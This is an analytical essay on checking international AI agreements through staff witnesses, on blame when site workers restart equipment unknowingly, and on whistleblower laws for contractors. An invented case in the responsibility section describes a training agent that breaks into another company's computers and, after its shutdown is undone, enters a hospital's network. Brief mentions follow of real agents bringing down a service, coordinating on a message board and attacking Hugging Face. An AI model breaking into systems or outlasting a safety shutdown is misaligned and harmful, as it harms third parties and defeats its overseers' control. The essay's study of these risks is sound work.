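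### Using people to check an agreement

Suppose that governments agree on limits for AI and want to know whether the others keep to them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organization RAND, describe six ways to check. Three depend on features of the chips or on devices attached to them, and much of that technology does not exist yet or has not faced a determined cheat. The other three depend on people, and governments could start using them sooner. Baker and colleagues call this personnel-based verification:

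- In a whistleblower program, employees report violations on purpose. The program can offer them anonymity, protection and money.
- In interviews, inspectors question employees, who may give a violation away without meaning to, for example by contradicting each other.
- Through national intelligence work, a government recruits informants, intercepts messages or breaks into computers, with or without the other side's cooperation.

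All three rely on how hard it is for many people to keep a secret. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 names 287 contributors, and Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini names 1,254. These counts probably leave out many people who could notice something, including the staff who build and maintain the data centers.

What an employee could notice depends on the kind of violation, and Baker and colleagues distinguish three. A declaration is what a company or government tells the inspectors about its chips, its models and how it uses them.

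| Violation | Staff who would have information about it |
|---|---|
| A false declaration about a model or its use | Researchers and engineers on the project; officials and managers who order the deception; specialists who trick the technical checks |
| Undeclared use of a known computing site | All of the above, and the staff who manage the computing cluster |
| A hidden computing site | Researchers, engineers, officials and specialists as above; construction, maintenance and security staff; suppliers; the people who design and set up the cluster; finance, procurement and legal staff |

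Maintenance and security staff appear only in the last row. A hidden site still needs guards and cooling, and anyone who works there knows that the building exists and is full of computers (question 1). If the site is known and only its use is secret, guards see the same racks whatever the use is. A false declaration about a model concerns its origin or behavior, and staff can't infer either from the building.

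The lists are only examples. Site staff could also learn of the other violations if a cheating company asked them to help hide one. The company might need someone in the data center to tamper with a power meter or a device on a chip. If a manager asked a technician to run a power cable around the meter, the technician would have a very good reason to suspect a false declaration, even without knowing anything about the model.

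### Letting employees check the declaration

Even at a hidden site, a guard may not realize that anything is wrong. The guard knows about the building but may assume that the inspectors do too. Baker and colleagues therefore propose to show employees the parts of the declaration that relate to their own work, so that they can compare it with what they have seen. In simplified form, the procedure would go like this:

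1. The company puts its declaration on a computer that stays under supervision.
2. Representatives of the company and of the inspectors watch the employee use it, but neither can see the screen. The inspectors cannot steal secrets in this way, and the company cannot see which entry makes the employee hesitate.
3. The inspectors take a digital fingerprint of the file. With it, they can check that the company showed its employees the same declaration that it gave to them.
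4. The employee talks to the inspectors privately in a building that the inspectors control, and tells them about any contradiction.

The company would have to send employees on such visits regularly, and all visits would be the same length, whether or not the employee had anything to report. Otherwise the company could identify a whistleblower from who went or who stayed longest. Both sides would agree on the permitted questions beforehand, and the company could ask its employees afterwards whether the inspectors had pressed them for trade secrets.

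With this arrangement, some of what site staff know becomes evidence. A guard can see that a site is missing from the list, or that technicians go into a supposedly empty hall every night. If a declaration lists 500 AI racks, a facility engineer can expect a load of 10 megawatts, at about 20 kilowatts per rack. An engineer who has been cooling 30 megawatts of servers could report the mismatch to the inspectors. Neither the guard nor the engineer could check a claim that the developer had tested whether its model could help with biological weapons.

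But site staff might not get the chance. Amazon's cloud division and the chipmaker TSMC each have around 100,000 employees, and Baker and colleagues accept that it would be impractical to send them all, so they suggest inviting mainly the most relevant ones. If the inspectors care most about models, they will probably choose researchers, although guards and engineers would be better witnesses to a hidden building.

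Baker and colleagues are also unsure how well any of this would work against a determined government. It could restrict the violation to a small group, vet everyone in it and keep them under surveillance. Everyone in the group might be loyal enough to lie. Rewards and protection give them more reason to report the violation, but nobody knows whether that would be enough. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalty, and Beri and Baker suggest AI researchers may need a larger share because they risk unusually lucrative careers. The same percentage would be far more money relative to a guard's pay.

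### The chance that at least one person reports

Some simple arithmetic shows why the size of the group matters so much. Suppose that n people know about a violation and that each of them reports it with probability p. Each person stays silent with probability 1 − p. If they decide independently, the probability that all of them stay silent is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so

chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − p)^n

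Suppose p, the chance that any one informed person reports, is 1% (an invented number). With 300 informed people, roughly the number of contributors to GPT-4, the chance of at least one report is about 95%, compared with 18% for 20 people. In the larger group, the secret will probably get out even if almost everyone is too timid or loyal to report it.

Nobody knows the real value of p. Beri and Baker studied people who reported, and we can't calculate a rate from their cases without knowing how many others had the same information. In the 19 of those cases where the wrongdoing was ongoing and its end date is known, it typically lasted about three years. If each person has a 1% chance of reporting per year, and decides afresh every year, the chance that at least one person in the group of 20 reports rises to 45% over three years. But people who have kept quiet for a year may well have already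 decided not to report.

The need-to-know rule can lower both numbers in the formula. If a company employs 300 people on a project but tells only 20 of them what it is for, the chance of a report falls from 95% to 18%. If it instead gives all 300 a fragment, and one in ten recognizes what the fragment means, and 1% of those report it, then p falls to 0.1% and the chance of a report to 26%. Letting employees read the declaration raises the chance again, to 78% if it enables half of the 300 to recognize the problem.

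The formula also assumes that people decide independently, and colleagues usually don't. They have the same managers, hear the same rumors and use the same hotline. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the staff trust the hotline, in which case each informed person has a 2% chance of reporting, and a 50% chance that they distrust it and nobody reports. The average is still 1%. Or suppose people work in teams of ten, and each team decides together, with a 1% chance of reporting.

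| | 300 informed people | 20 informed people |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone decides independently | 95% | 18% |
| Everyone trusts or distrusts the same hotline | 50% | 17% |
| Teams of ten act as one | 26% | 2% |

When everyone relies on the same hotline, the chance of a report hardly changes for the small group, but the large group loses most of its advantage. The chance of a report cannot exceed the 50% chance that people trust the hotline, no matter how many of them know about the wrongdoing. A government that relied on large numbers of witnesses would therefore do better to offer several separate ways to report than to add more witnesses who all depend on one.

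Recent events at AI companies suggest that workers' willingness to speak can rise or fall together. Koch (2026) reports in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026, said he had been told the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. Koch founded AIWI and is not neutral in the researchers' dispute with OpenAI. But colleagues who believe Balesni's account may all become more cautious at once, including those not involved in the case.

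People can also encourage each other to speak up. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and publicly accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, a colleague wrote in a group chat that "it's what we've all been saying". Researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Google also discussed his posts, and some AI workers began to urge their executives to pause development. They were expressing a view about risk, not reporting a hidden violation, but many people had apparently held that view privately until one of them said it in public.

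A large workforce also produces mistaken reports. If 10,000 employees of honest companies each have a 0.1% chance of misreading something harmless and reporting it, inspectors should expect about ten false alarms. The SEC received nearly 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 people. Many of the other tips may have been sincere, but someone still had to read them, and critics say the SEC's team of 30 to 50 people is far too small. Inspectors who received that many tips might overlook a guard's report of one odd delivery.

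### Fewer people in the building

Personnel-based verification works less well if AI systems take over the work of potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues expect this to happen to some extent in research and engineering, but they think people may remain as leaders, overseers of AI systems in use, and staff who build and maintain data centers. Site staff could then make up a larger share of the witnesses, though they know the least about the models.

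The number of workers on site may also fall as robots take over patrols and more of the work moves off site. Suppose a hidden site has 120 workers, as many as Ashburn has on a busy day, and all of them know it is hidden. If each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 70%. If robots and remote operation reduce the staff to 30, that chance falls to 26%.

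A patrol robot's camera may record more than a guard would remember. But the company controls the recording and can delete it, and an inspector can't ask for the recording without knowing that the site exists. Remote operators could still be witnesses, and one who looks after several sites may know of more buildings than any guard does. But they learn about each building from the dashboard, so they could miss a hall that the company left off it.

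Automation will not soon remove every human witness. A hidden site still needs builders, suppliers and finance staff, and Baker and colleagues include them among the people who would know about it. They also say an agreement could require developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A cheating developer could remove or omit that training, but some people would have to be involved, and any of them could report it.

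## Who is responsible when the people on site did not know

Site staff can't report a danger they don't recognize, but they can still contribute to it by repairing a machine or switching it on. On the usual view in philosophy, people are responsible for an action only if they had enough control over it and knew enough about what they were doing. Philosophers call the second requirement the knowledge condition.

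The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the condition with John, who works at a fitness center and presses a button on the wall. The button starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse. Alvarez and Littlejohn, in *When Ignorance is No Excuse*, note that philosophers hardly dispute such an excuse if the ignorance was not the person's own fault.

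But John's ignorance may have been his own fault. Perhaps he threw away the instruction booklet on his first day, or ignored a sign above the button. Most philosophers think this kind of ignorance does not fully excuse him.

### An order to restore power

Suppose a developer is training an agent on a cluster in a rented building. On Friday evening, the developer's safety team finds that the agent has broken into another company's computers. The team no longer trusts its own software to contain the agent, so it has the night shift cut power to the racks. On Saturday morning, an operations manager at the developer, who has a deadline to meet, orders the maintenance contractor to restore power to row 14 by noon. The manager knows that the safety team asked for the shutdown but has not read its report. Orders at this site never include reasons. The contractor's technician checks that the equipment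 is electrically safe and closes the breakers. The training software resumes from its last saved copy, and by Sunday the agent is inside a hospital's network.

This case is invented, but OpenAI did something similar in July 2026. After its agents brought down a service, the company repaired it and resumed the tests before its incident leaders knew about the agents' message board.

The technician knew that closing the breakers would start the computers and that they could refuse, but did not know what the computers would run, that anybody had shut them down for safety, or that a hospital could be harmed. The technician's mistake is much like John's about the light switch, unless the technician should have found these things out.

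### Ignorance that is one's own fault

To blame John for his ignorance, we have to find something he did or failed to do that caused it. The philosopher Holly Smith calls this a benighting act. Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen argue that the search for one rarely ends in blame:

1. People who do wrong out of ignorance are to blame only if they are to blame for the ignorance.
2. Nobody can choose beliefs at will, so they are to blame for the ignorance only if an earlier benighting act of theirs caused it.
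3. They are to blame for the benighting act only if they knew at the time that it was wrong.
4. If they didn't know, we have to look for a still earlier act that caused that ignorance, and so on, until we find one that they knew was wrong.

On this argument, most people who act in ignorance are blameless, because they never knowingly did wrong in failing to find out more. The technician could have phoned the developer but did not think of it, and so did not knowingly do wrong by not phoning. By the same reasoning, the manager is not to blame for leaving the safety report unread if it never occurred to the manager that it was worth reading.

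Most philosophers find this too lenient. William FitzPatrick thinks people are to blame for their ignorance if we could reasonably have expected them to avoid it, given their abilities and opportunities, but they failed to because of a vice such as arrogance, laziness or a lack of curiosity. His example is Mr. Potter, a ruthless businessman who sincerely believes his methods are acceptable. Neil Levy replies that Mr. Potter doesn't see his vices as vices, so he has no reason of his own to correct them, and we can't reasonably expect him to. *Ethics of ignorance* (Wieland 2020) describes another view, that people are to blame for their ignorance whenever it comes from a lack of moral concern.

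We can judge the manager without settling this dispute, since the manager knew that a safety team had wanted the cluster off. According to Alexander Guerrero, people who are unsure whether an action is permissible can be to blame for going ahead, even if their uncertainty is nobody's fault, because the possible harm to others is a reason to hold back. The manager had an obvious reason for doubt and could have checked by reading one report.

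### When the employer forbids questions

FitzPatrick's test is much more favorable to the technician, because it takes into account a person's opportunities to learn. The technician cannot open the safety team's files and may be fired for asking what a customer's machines do. We cannot reasonably expect people to find out what their employer prevents them from learning.

Guerrero's principle seems harder on the technician, since anyone at an AI facility could have a vague worry about what the machines are doing, but such a worry can hardly oblige a technician to refuse every unexplained order. If one such order in 10,000 undoes a safety shutdown, a technician who refused them all would block 9,999 legitimate jobs to stop that one, and some of those jobs may keep a hospital's computers running. The odds would be very different if the safety team had hung a tag on the breaker that said "Do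 not switch on" and gave a phone number. A technician who removed the tag without calling would be like John ignoring the sign, and a rule against asking about customers' work would be no excuse.

The technician could also have asked whether the person who switched the equipment off knew it was going back on. That question reveals nothing about the model, and electricians have good reason to ask it anyway, since somebody might be working on the equipment. A technician who was free to ask and didn't bother deserves a little blame, though far less than the manager. If the contractor punishes technicians for asking even that, the blame belongs to whoever made the rule.

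Signing the contract, and so accepting the rule, can fairly be called a benighting act if the technician took the job because it offered an excuse not to know. But most people take a maintenance job because they need work, and ordinary data centers have similar rules to protect their customers' privacy. The technician's excuse becomes weaker if they learn that earlier orders have caused harm and carry on as before.

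### Many hands

The simplest answer is that responsibility lies with the people who met both conditions, knowledge and control. This also puts pressure on those who can change something. A manager who expects to be blamed will probably read the next report. Blaming technicians would not have this effect, because they don't receive the reports.

The trouble is that the knowledge and the control may belong to different people.

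| | Knew of the safety shutdown | Knew the reason for it | Could have prevented the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety team | Yes | Yes | By locking or tagging the breakers |
| Operations manager | Yes | No | Yes |
| Technician | No | No | Yes, but had no reason to |
| Executives who decided that orders give no reasons | No | No | By requiring the safety team's approval for restarts |

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about public officials. So many people contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the result. Thompson proposed asking whether each official's acts or omissions helped cause the result, and whether the official acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejected both blaming only the person at the top and blaming the organization as a whole.

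If we do this for the restored power, the manager deserves the most blame. The safety team deserves some too, because it knew the danger and left the breakers unmarked. The executives' share depends on whether they could have foreseen that someone would restart a cluster without knowing why it was off. They probably could have, since hospitals, factories and power plants have long had procedures to stop people from switching on equipment that others have switched off.

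### Taking part without knowing much

Responsibility could also extend to everyone who contributed. In his book *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that people who intentionally take part in a group's project are accountable for what the group does, even if their own part made no difference. He discusses the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which each airman took part in burning the city, although it would have burned without any one of them. If being replaceable were an excuse, a thousand people could destroy a city and none of them would be accountable. Some contributors also feel responsible, as Ruth Huddleston did for her work at Oak Ridge, although nobody had told her what it was for.

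Kutz's argument depends on a shared aim, so it doesn't fit the case of the restored power well. The technician meant to keep a building running, and nobody at the developer wanted the agent in a hospital's network. The argument fits better when the customer is paying for the harm itself, as with the mass surveillance on Microsoft's cloud that the Guardian's sources described. A technician who knew about such a project and kept its servers running would be taking part in it.

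Accountability comes in degrees and need not mean blame, so it can extend even to the electricity company and the cleaners without treating them all as complicit. A technician who unknowingly helped cause harm may still owe investigators an honest account, and should ask questions before carrying out another order of the same kind. These duties begin when the technician learns what happened.

### Keeping others from knowing

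If somebody had painted over the sign above John's button, we would blame that person more than John, who no longer had a fair chance to avoid hurting Mary. Similarly, a developer that hides the reason for a shutdown takes away the technician's chance to refuse, so it should make sure that somebody who knows the reason checks the order. On this view, responsibility moves up to whoever imposed the secrecy, and a company can't reduce the total responsibility by telling its workers less.

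A developer would nevertheless be reckless to tell every contractor everything. Secrecy protects trade secrets and tenants' privacy, and it can also protect the public. If word got out that a particular cluster held an agent skilled at breaking into computers, thieves would know where to steal it.

Secrecy also causes problems outside the building. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Katyal argues that one of the central obstacles to accountability is that many algorithms are proprietary, which helps companies resist scrutiny. She is mainly concerned with discrimination and sees whistleblower protection as one remedy.

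In the case of the restored power, the developer can maintain both security and safety, because a "Do not switch on" tag contains nothing a thief could use. Security may justify hiding from the technician what the agent did, but not that somebody wanted the power off. In harder cases, a worker could judge an order only by knowing the secret itself, so the developer has to judge it instead and is responsible if it gets it wrong.

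### The moral crumple zone

An investigator trying to establish who started the cluster will probably find the technician first, because the order has the technician's name on it, door records show their badge, and the breakers closed at 11:40. The safety report is harder to find because it is in a restricted file, and the decision to leave reasons out of orders may have been made years ago.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls people in this position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a complex automated system, the nearest person can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the system and, often, of those who designed and ran it.

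Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979. At four in the morning, two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically, as intended, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained out. Someone had left the valves that should have let in more water closed after a routine test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed that they were closed. The operators had to judge the water level from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full, so they concluded that there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

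Two weeks later, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error. Elish acknowledges that the operators had made serious errors. But their instruments were misleading, and the plant's managers had known about the clogging for weeks without shutting down the reactor. Workers had also cut corners when testing the valves, on the managers' instructions. Elish argues that operators can make real mistakes and still get far more than their share of the blame. After Chernobyl, Soviet experts similarly blamed the operators and left out the defect in the rods.

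It would still be a mistake to excuse technicians from all blame, because they might then stop caring what they switch on. A fair investigation would hold the technician responsible only for what they could check at the breaker: whether there was a tag, whether the equipment was electrically safe, and whether the order came from someone with the authority to give it. Contracted technicians are easy to replace, so they will find it hard to insist on such an investigation, and if they are replaced, many people will take that as proof of guilt.

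### Willful blindness

US law treats people as knowing a fact if they deliberately avoided learning it. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the Supreme Court said this "willful blindness" requires that a person believe the fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it.

The technician met neither requirement. A manager who was too busy to read the safety report was careless, which isn't enough for willful blindness. A manager who guessed that the report described a dangerous agent, and deleted it unread to be able to deny knowing, would probably count as willfully blind. The executives' rule about reasons might also count if they made it because they suspected that workers would refuse some orders if they understood them, but not if they made it to protect secrets.

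### Adding up what employees know

Between May 1983 and July 1984, a customer named James McDonough went to the same branch of the Bank of New England 31 times and handed a teller two to four checks at once. Each check was for less than $10,000, but together they always came to more, and he left with the cash. Banks had to report cash withdrawals above $10,000, but the bank reported none of McDonough's until it received a subpoena. At the bank's criminal trial, the judge told the jury that the bank knew whatever its employees knew between them, so if one employee knew one part of the reporting rule and another knew a different part, the bank knew both.

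The jury convicted the bank but acquitted McDonough and both head tellers on trial. The First Circuit upheld the conviction in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). It called the judge's instruction on what the bank knew necessary, because large companies divide knowledge into small parts and could otherwise plead ignorance of the whole. The jury separately had to find that the bank acted willfully, which required either an employee who acted willfully or "flagrant organizational indifference" to the law.

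This looks like a remedy for the problem of many hands. In the restored-power case, the safety team knew the agent was dangerous, and the manager knew the cluster was about to restart. If a court added these together, it would find that the developer knew it was restarting a dangerous agent. The technician's knowledge might not count, because the technician works for a contractor and the First Circuit wrote about a company's own employees.

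Other courts have been skeptical of combining what different employees knew. The D.C. Circuit's *USA v. Science Applications Intl* (2010) concerned a company that advised the US nuclear regulator on recycling radioactive material and certified that it had no conflicts of interest, while also working for firms involved in that recycling. The government sued under the False Claims Act, which penalizes companies that knowingly submit false bills to it. The trial judge told the jurors to combine the employees' knowledge into "one collective pool of information". They awarded only $78 for breach of contract but found that the company had knowingly submitted false claims, which brought the total to about $6.5 million. The appeals court threw out the false claims finding and ordered a new trial. It objected that the instruction let jurors treat a failure of communication as fraud by combining innocent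 knowledge from people who might never have met.

The same court left another way to hold such a company liable. A structure that kept a contractor from learning that its bills were false may help prove deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard for the truth. Congress wrote the law partly to deal with "ostrich-like conduct" by corporate officers who shield themselves from what their subordinates know. A court that followed this reasoning would ask why the manager could order a restart without reading the safety team's report, instead of adding together what the manager and the team knew.

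Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026), in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics*, conclude that adding up employees' knowledge has had little practical effect. They point out that even in the bank's case, the appeals court relied on a head teller who knew the rule and once deliberately filed no report because McDonough was "a good customer". The jury had acquitted her. In a later case against the utility Pacific Gas and Electric, a judge accepted that a grand jury could consider employees' collective knowledge, but the trial jury could find that the company had acted willfully only if a particular employee had. Nyquist and colleagues work for Covington & Burling, a law firm that represents companies, and they welcome a narrower doctrine, but their reading agrees with what the D.C. Circuit wrote about the bank's case.

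Prosecutors have also lost interest in the idea. In December 2025, according to Nyquist and colleagues, senior Justice Department officials said that they generally wanted to pursue a company only if they could also charge an individual. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, quotes a May 2025 department memo that makes prosecuting individuals the department's "first priority". Under this approach, a company cannot be guilty merely because its departments did not talk to each other, which is fair to companies that made an honest mistake. But if the law required knowledge of the danger, prosecutors could charge nobody over the restored power. The technician and the manager did not know about the danger, and the safety team knew but did not order the restart.

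In *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, Diamantis criticizes the law for applying one doctrine of knowledge to all corporations, even though knowledge works differently in companies of different sizes and industries. A developer whose software can search all of its records overnight has less excuse for not connecting two reports than a bank that relied on paper memos in 1983.

### If the developer did not understand the system either

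Suppose instead that the safety team did not know what the agent had done. It had only seen some odd readings, could not tell whether the agent was dangerous, and cut the power as a precaution. Combining what the employees knew would no longer help a court, because none of them knew whether the agent was dangerous.

The technician has an even better excuse in this version, because asking the developer could not have revealed the danger. The developer's excuse depends on how specifically people must foresee a harm to be responsible for it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* lists the need for foresight as one of the two most significant debates in the field. Zimmerman thinks people must have had the specific kind of harm in mind, while others think it is enough to believe that someone might get hurt. Nobody at the developer had thought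 of a hospital, but the safety team had turned off the cluster because someone might get hurt.

Unlike John, who thought he knew what the button did, the developer knows that it does not fully understand its agent, so Guerrero's principle fully applies to it. It also has options that the technician lacks, such as running more tests, reading more of the agent's records or leaving the cluster off until Monday. If it failed to use them, its ignorance may be its own fault. OpenAI monitored its research runs less closely before the attack on Hugging Face. Whether that was negligent depends on what it had the resources to check and how dangerous it had reason to think those runs were.

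Developers could fairly reply that nobody fully understands a new technology, and that blaming them for every surprise would end research. They may be right about blame, but the law sometimes makes people pay for harm without finding them at fault. In the United States, a company that blasts rock with explosives generally has to pay for the damage even if it took every precaution. Legislators could treat some AI training the same way. The hospital would then be compensated without having to prove what anyone knew.

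A developer cannot warn the technician about a danger it has not discovered, but it can say that it does not know whether the cluster is safe. If it does not say so, it withholds information the technician could have used, because that uncertainty is reason enough to leave the power off.

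## Reporting a concern on partial knowledge

A guard who sees two racks of servers leave through the loading dock at three in the morning may be watching a theft, an attempt to hide computers from inspectors or an ordinary repair. Whistleblower laws do not require the guard to know which. They forbid employers to punish people for reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger, and they usually protect someone who had good grounds but turns out to be wrong. But most are better suited to employees who report on their own employer, whereas a contracted guard at an AI facility works for one company and observes another.

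### What counts as a reasonable belief

State whistleblower laws word the required belief differently. Illinois's general whistleblower law requires a "good faith belief", so the reporter must sincerely think that something is wrong. New York protects people who reasonably believe that something is wrong, and California protects those who have reasonable cause to believe it. In those two states, a sensible person in the reporter's position would also have to find the belief justified.

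For site staff, a lot depends on how much the test assumes a reasonable person knows. In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide for legislators, Ganz and Koch (2026) recommend asking what a reasonable person with similar expertise would have believed in the same circumstances. US courts already use a similar test under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report fraud at listed companies. In Allen v. Administrative Review Board (2008), a federal appeals court ruled against an accountant after judging the accountant's belief by what someone trained in accounting should have known.

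A guard who reads "weights exfiltrated" on a whiteboard and looks up the words could reasonably conclude that someone has stolen a model. A court would expect a safety researcher to know that the words could also describe a test result. Training can also help a reporter. An electrician who sees a cable bypassing a power meter has good grounds to suspect cheating, while a guard might not recognize what the cable does.

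Judging people by their own training therefore protects site staff from losing a case just because an expert would have known better. But their beliefs must still be reasonable, and no guard could reasonably conclude from how a rack looks that the model on it can help someone make a biological weapon.

### Who is protected in California

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, companies that train AI models with very large amounts of computing power. A frontier developer may not punish a "covered employee" for reporting that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. To count as catastrophic, a risk must threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or a billion dollars in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert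 help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

SB 53 defines a covered employee as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". On a plain reading, this leaves out guards and technicians. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research institute, points out that the definition could be read more broadly. Critical safety incidents include unauthorized access to a model's weights that causes injury or loss of property, so anyone who works on information security arguably addresses the risk of one. A guard who protects the servers from theft could make the same argument, though courts may have to decide whether it succeeds. Even if it succeeds, it would help only guards employed directly by the developer, because SB 53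 does not cover contractors.

Other employees in California can rely on section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, which protects reports of illegal conduct in any industry. SB 53 leaves that section intact and makes more conduct illegal. For example, a frontier developer now breaks the law if it misleads the public about catastrophic risk or fails to report a critical safety incident within 15 days. A contracted guard is an employee of the security vendor, so section 1102.5 should stop the vendor from firing the guard for reporting such a violation. It does not protect anyone who reports a danger that involves no illegal conduct.

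SB 53 also lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The office must review reports from developers, but it may ignore those from the public. Most of the incidents the law lists count only if someone has already been harmed, so two missing racks would not qualify.

### Whose wrongdoing the guard may report

New York's general law appears to protect some contractors much better. The New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition* covers individuals who work as independent contractors. It also protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the danger breaks no law. But the danger has to come from an "activity, policy or practice of the employer". A vendor's guard who reports a developer's AI system may have no protection unless the vendor is involved too, because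 the developer is only the vendor's client. A self-employed technician whom the developer hires directly does not have this problem.

According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, originally had a section protecting employees, including contractors and subcontractors. The legislature removed that section when it amended the law in 2026. Davis Polk, another law firm, lists the lack of these protections among the main differences from California's law.

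Illinois adopted an AI safety law on July 6, 2026, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's definition of a covered employee almost word for word. It also adds a sentence to the state's general Whistleblower Act that bars employers from punishing employees for disclosing in good faith "any violation" of the new law. The new law's main clauses protect reports about the employer's own practices, but the added sentence does not specify who must have committed the violation, so a vendor's guard could probably use it to report a developer. However, the new law deals mostly with published safety plans, audits and incident reports, and guards rarely learn whether a developer has handled those properly.

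At the federal level there is only a bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which senators from both parties introduced in May 2025. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, thought it as likely to pass as any AI measure they had seen, but in June 2026 it was still in committee, according to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The bill would cover independent contractors and former workers (U.S. Senate, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). It would protect reports that a company had failed to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger, even if the company had broken no law, and no contract could remove that protection. In the text before the U.S. Congress, however, the employer is whoever pays the person for the work. The bill would therefore stop a vendor from firing a guard for such a report, but it might not stop a developer from asking the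 vendor to send a different guard.

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 deals with contracted staff best, because it covers people who work for contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. They may report on their own employer or any other organization they deal with through their work, and a reasonable suspicion is enough. Under the EU's AI Act, these protections have applied to reports of breaches of that act since August 2, 2026. They do not cover reports of dangers that involve no breach of the rules, and each member state has written the directive into national law differently.

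| Law, late 2026 | Are contractors covered? | What may people report? | To whom? | Belief required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | No | Danger from a catastrophic risk; violations of SB 53 | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, safety staff who can investigate | Reasonable cause |
| California section 1102.5 (in force) | Only as employees of the contractor | Violations of law | Government agencies, managers, colleagues who can investigate | Reasonable cause |
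| EU directive and AI Act (in force) | Yes, and their staff | Breaches of the AI Act | Internal channel or authorities; the public in some cases | Reasonable grounds |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not passed) | Independent contractors | Failure to deal with serious dangers; security flaws; violations of law | Regulators, Justice Department, Congress, the company | Reasonable belief |
| Illinois AI law (from January 2027) | No | As in SB 53 | State emergency agency, otherwise as in SB 53 | Reasonable cause |
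| Illinois Whistleblower Act (in force, AI clause from January 2027) | Only as employees of the contractor | The employer's violations and dangers; any violation of the AI law | Government agencies; supervisors, including some at partner firms | Good faith |
| New York section 740 (in force) | Self-employed individuals | The employer's violations and dangers | Usually a supervisor first, then public bodies | Reasonable belief |

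### Hardware that leaves at night

The guard at the loading dock still has to decide how suspicious the two racks are. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one company in 1,000 is secretly moving AI servers to a hidden site. A guard at one of that company's sites has a 20% chance of seeing hardware leave on any given night. At an honest company the chance is 2%, because servers sometimes go out for repair at odd hours.

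Although a removal is ten times as likely at a dishonest company, most removals happen at honest companies if dishonest ones are rare enough. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 companies with one guard each, ten companies are dishonest, and two of their guards see hardware leave. The other 9,990 are honest, and about 200 of their guards see the same thing. Only two of the roughly 202 guards who see a removal work for a dishonest company, so a guard who suspects dishonesty because of a removal has about a 1% chance of being right.

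It is easier to add more sightings if we work with odds. Before anyone sees anything, the odds of wrongdoing are 1 to 999, and each independent sighting multiplies them by ten:

odds after k sightings = (1 ÷ 999) × 10^k

| Independent sightings | Odds of wrongdoing | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 to 999 | 1% |
| 2 | 100 to 999 | 9% |
| 3 | 1,000 to 999 | 50% |
| 4 | 10,000 to 999 | 91% |

Suppose the company has three sites, and the guard at each sees hardware leave that night. Each guard has good reason to think the removal was legitimate. If all three tell the same person, that person should put the chance of wrongdoing at one in two. If they tell three different supervisors, each supervisor hears one weak report and will probably forget it.

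The law does not handle this situation well. People who put the chance of wrongdoing at 1% do not believe that their company is doing wrong, so they would fail New York's test and even the lenient one in Illinois. All three guards would fail for this reason, although their combined knowledge deserves an urgent investigation. Even the EU's "reasonable suspicion" may require more than 1%. Each guard can, however, reasonably believe that hardware left the building at ten past three. A company that wants such reports has to promise not to punish people who describe what they saw without accusing anyone, because the law may not protect them.

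### Sightings that share a cause

The odds grow this fast only if the sightings are independent, meaning that one removal does not make another more likely, whether the company is honest or dishonest. Two guards who watch the same truck provide little more evidence than one, because the second mainly confirms that the first saw correctly.

Removals at different sites can also have the same innocent cause, such as a faulty part that the company is replacing everywhere. Suppose, after a first removal, the next guard has an 80% chance of seeing one at a dishonest company and a 40% chance at an honest one. The second and third sightings each only double the odds that the company is dishonest. Three sightings give a probability of about 4%, instead of 50%. Gossip has a similar effect, because guards who have heard about a mysterious truck will watch the dock more closely and remember more.

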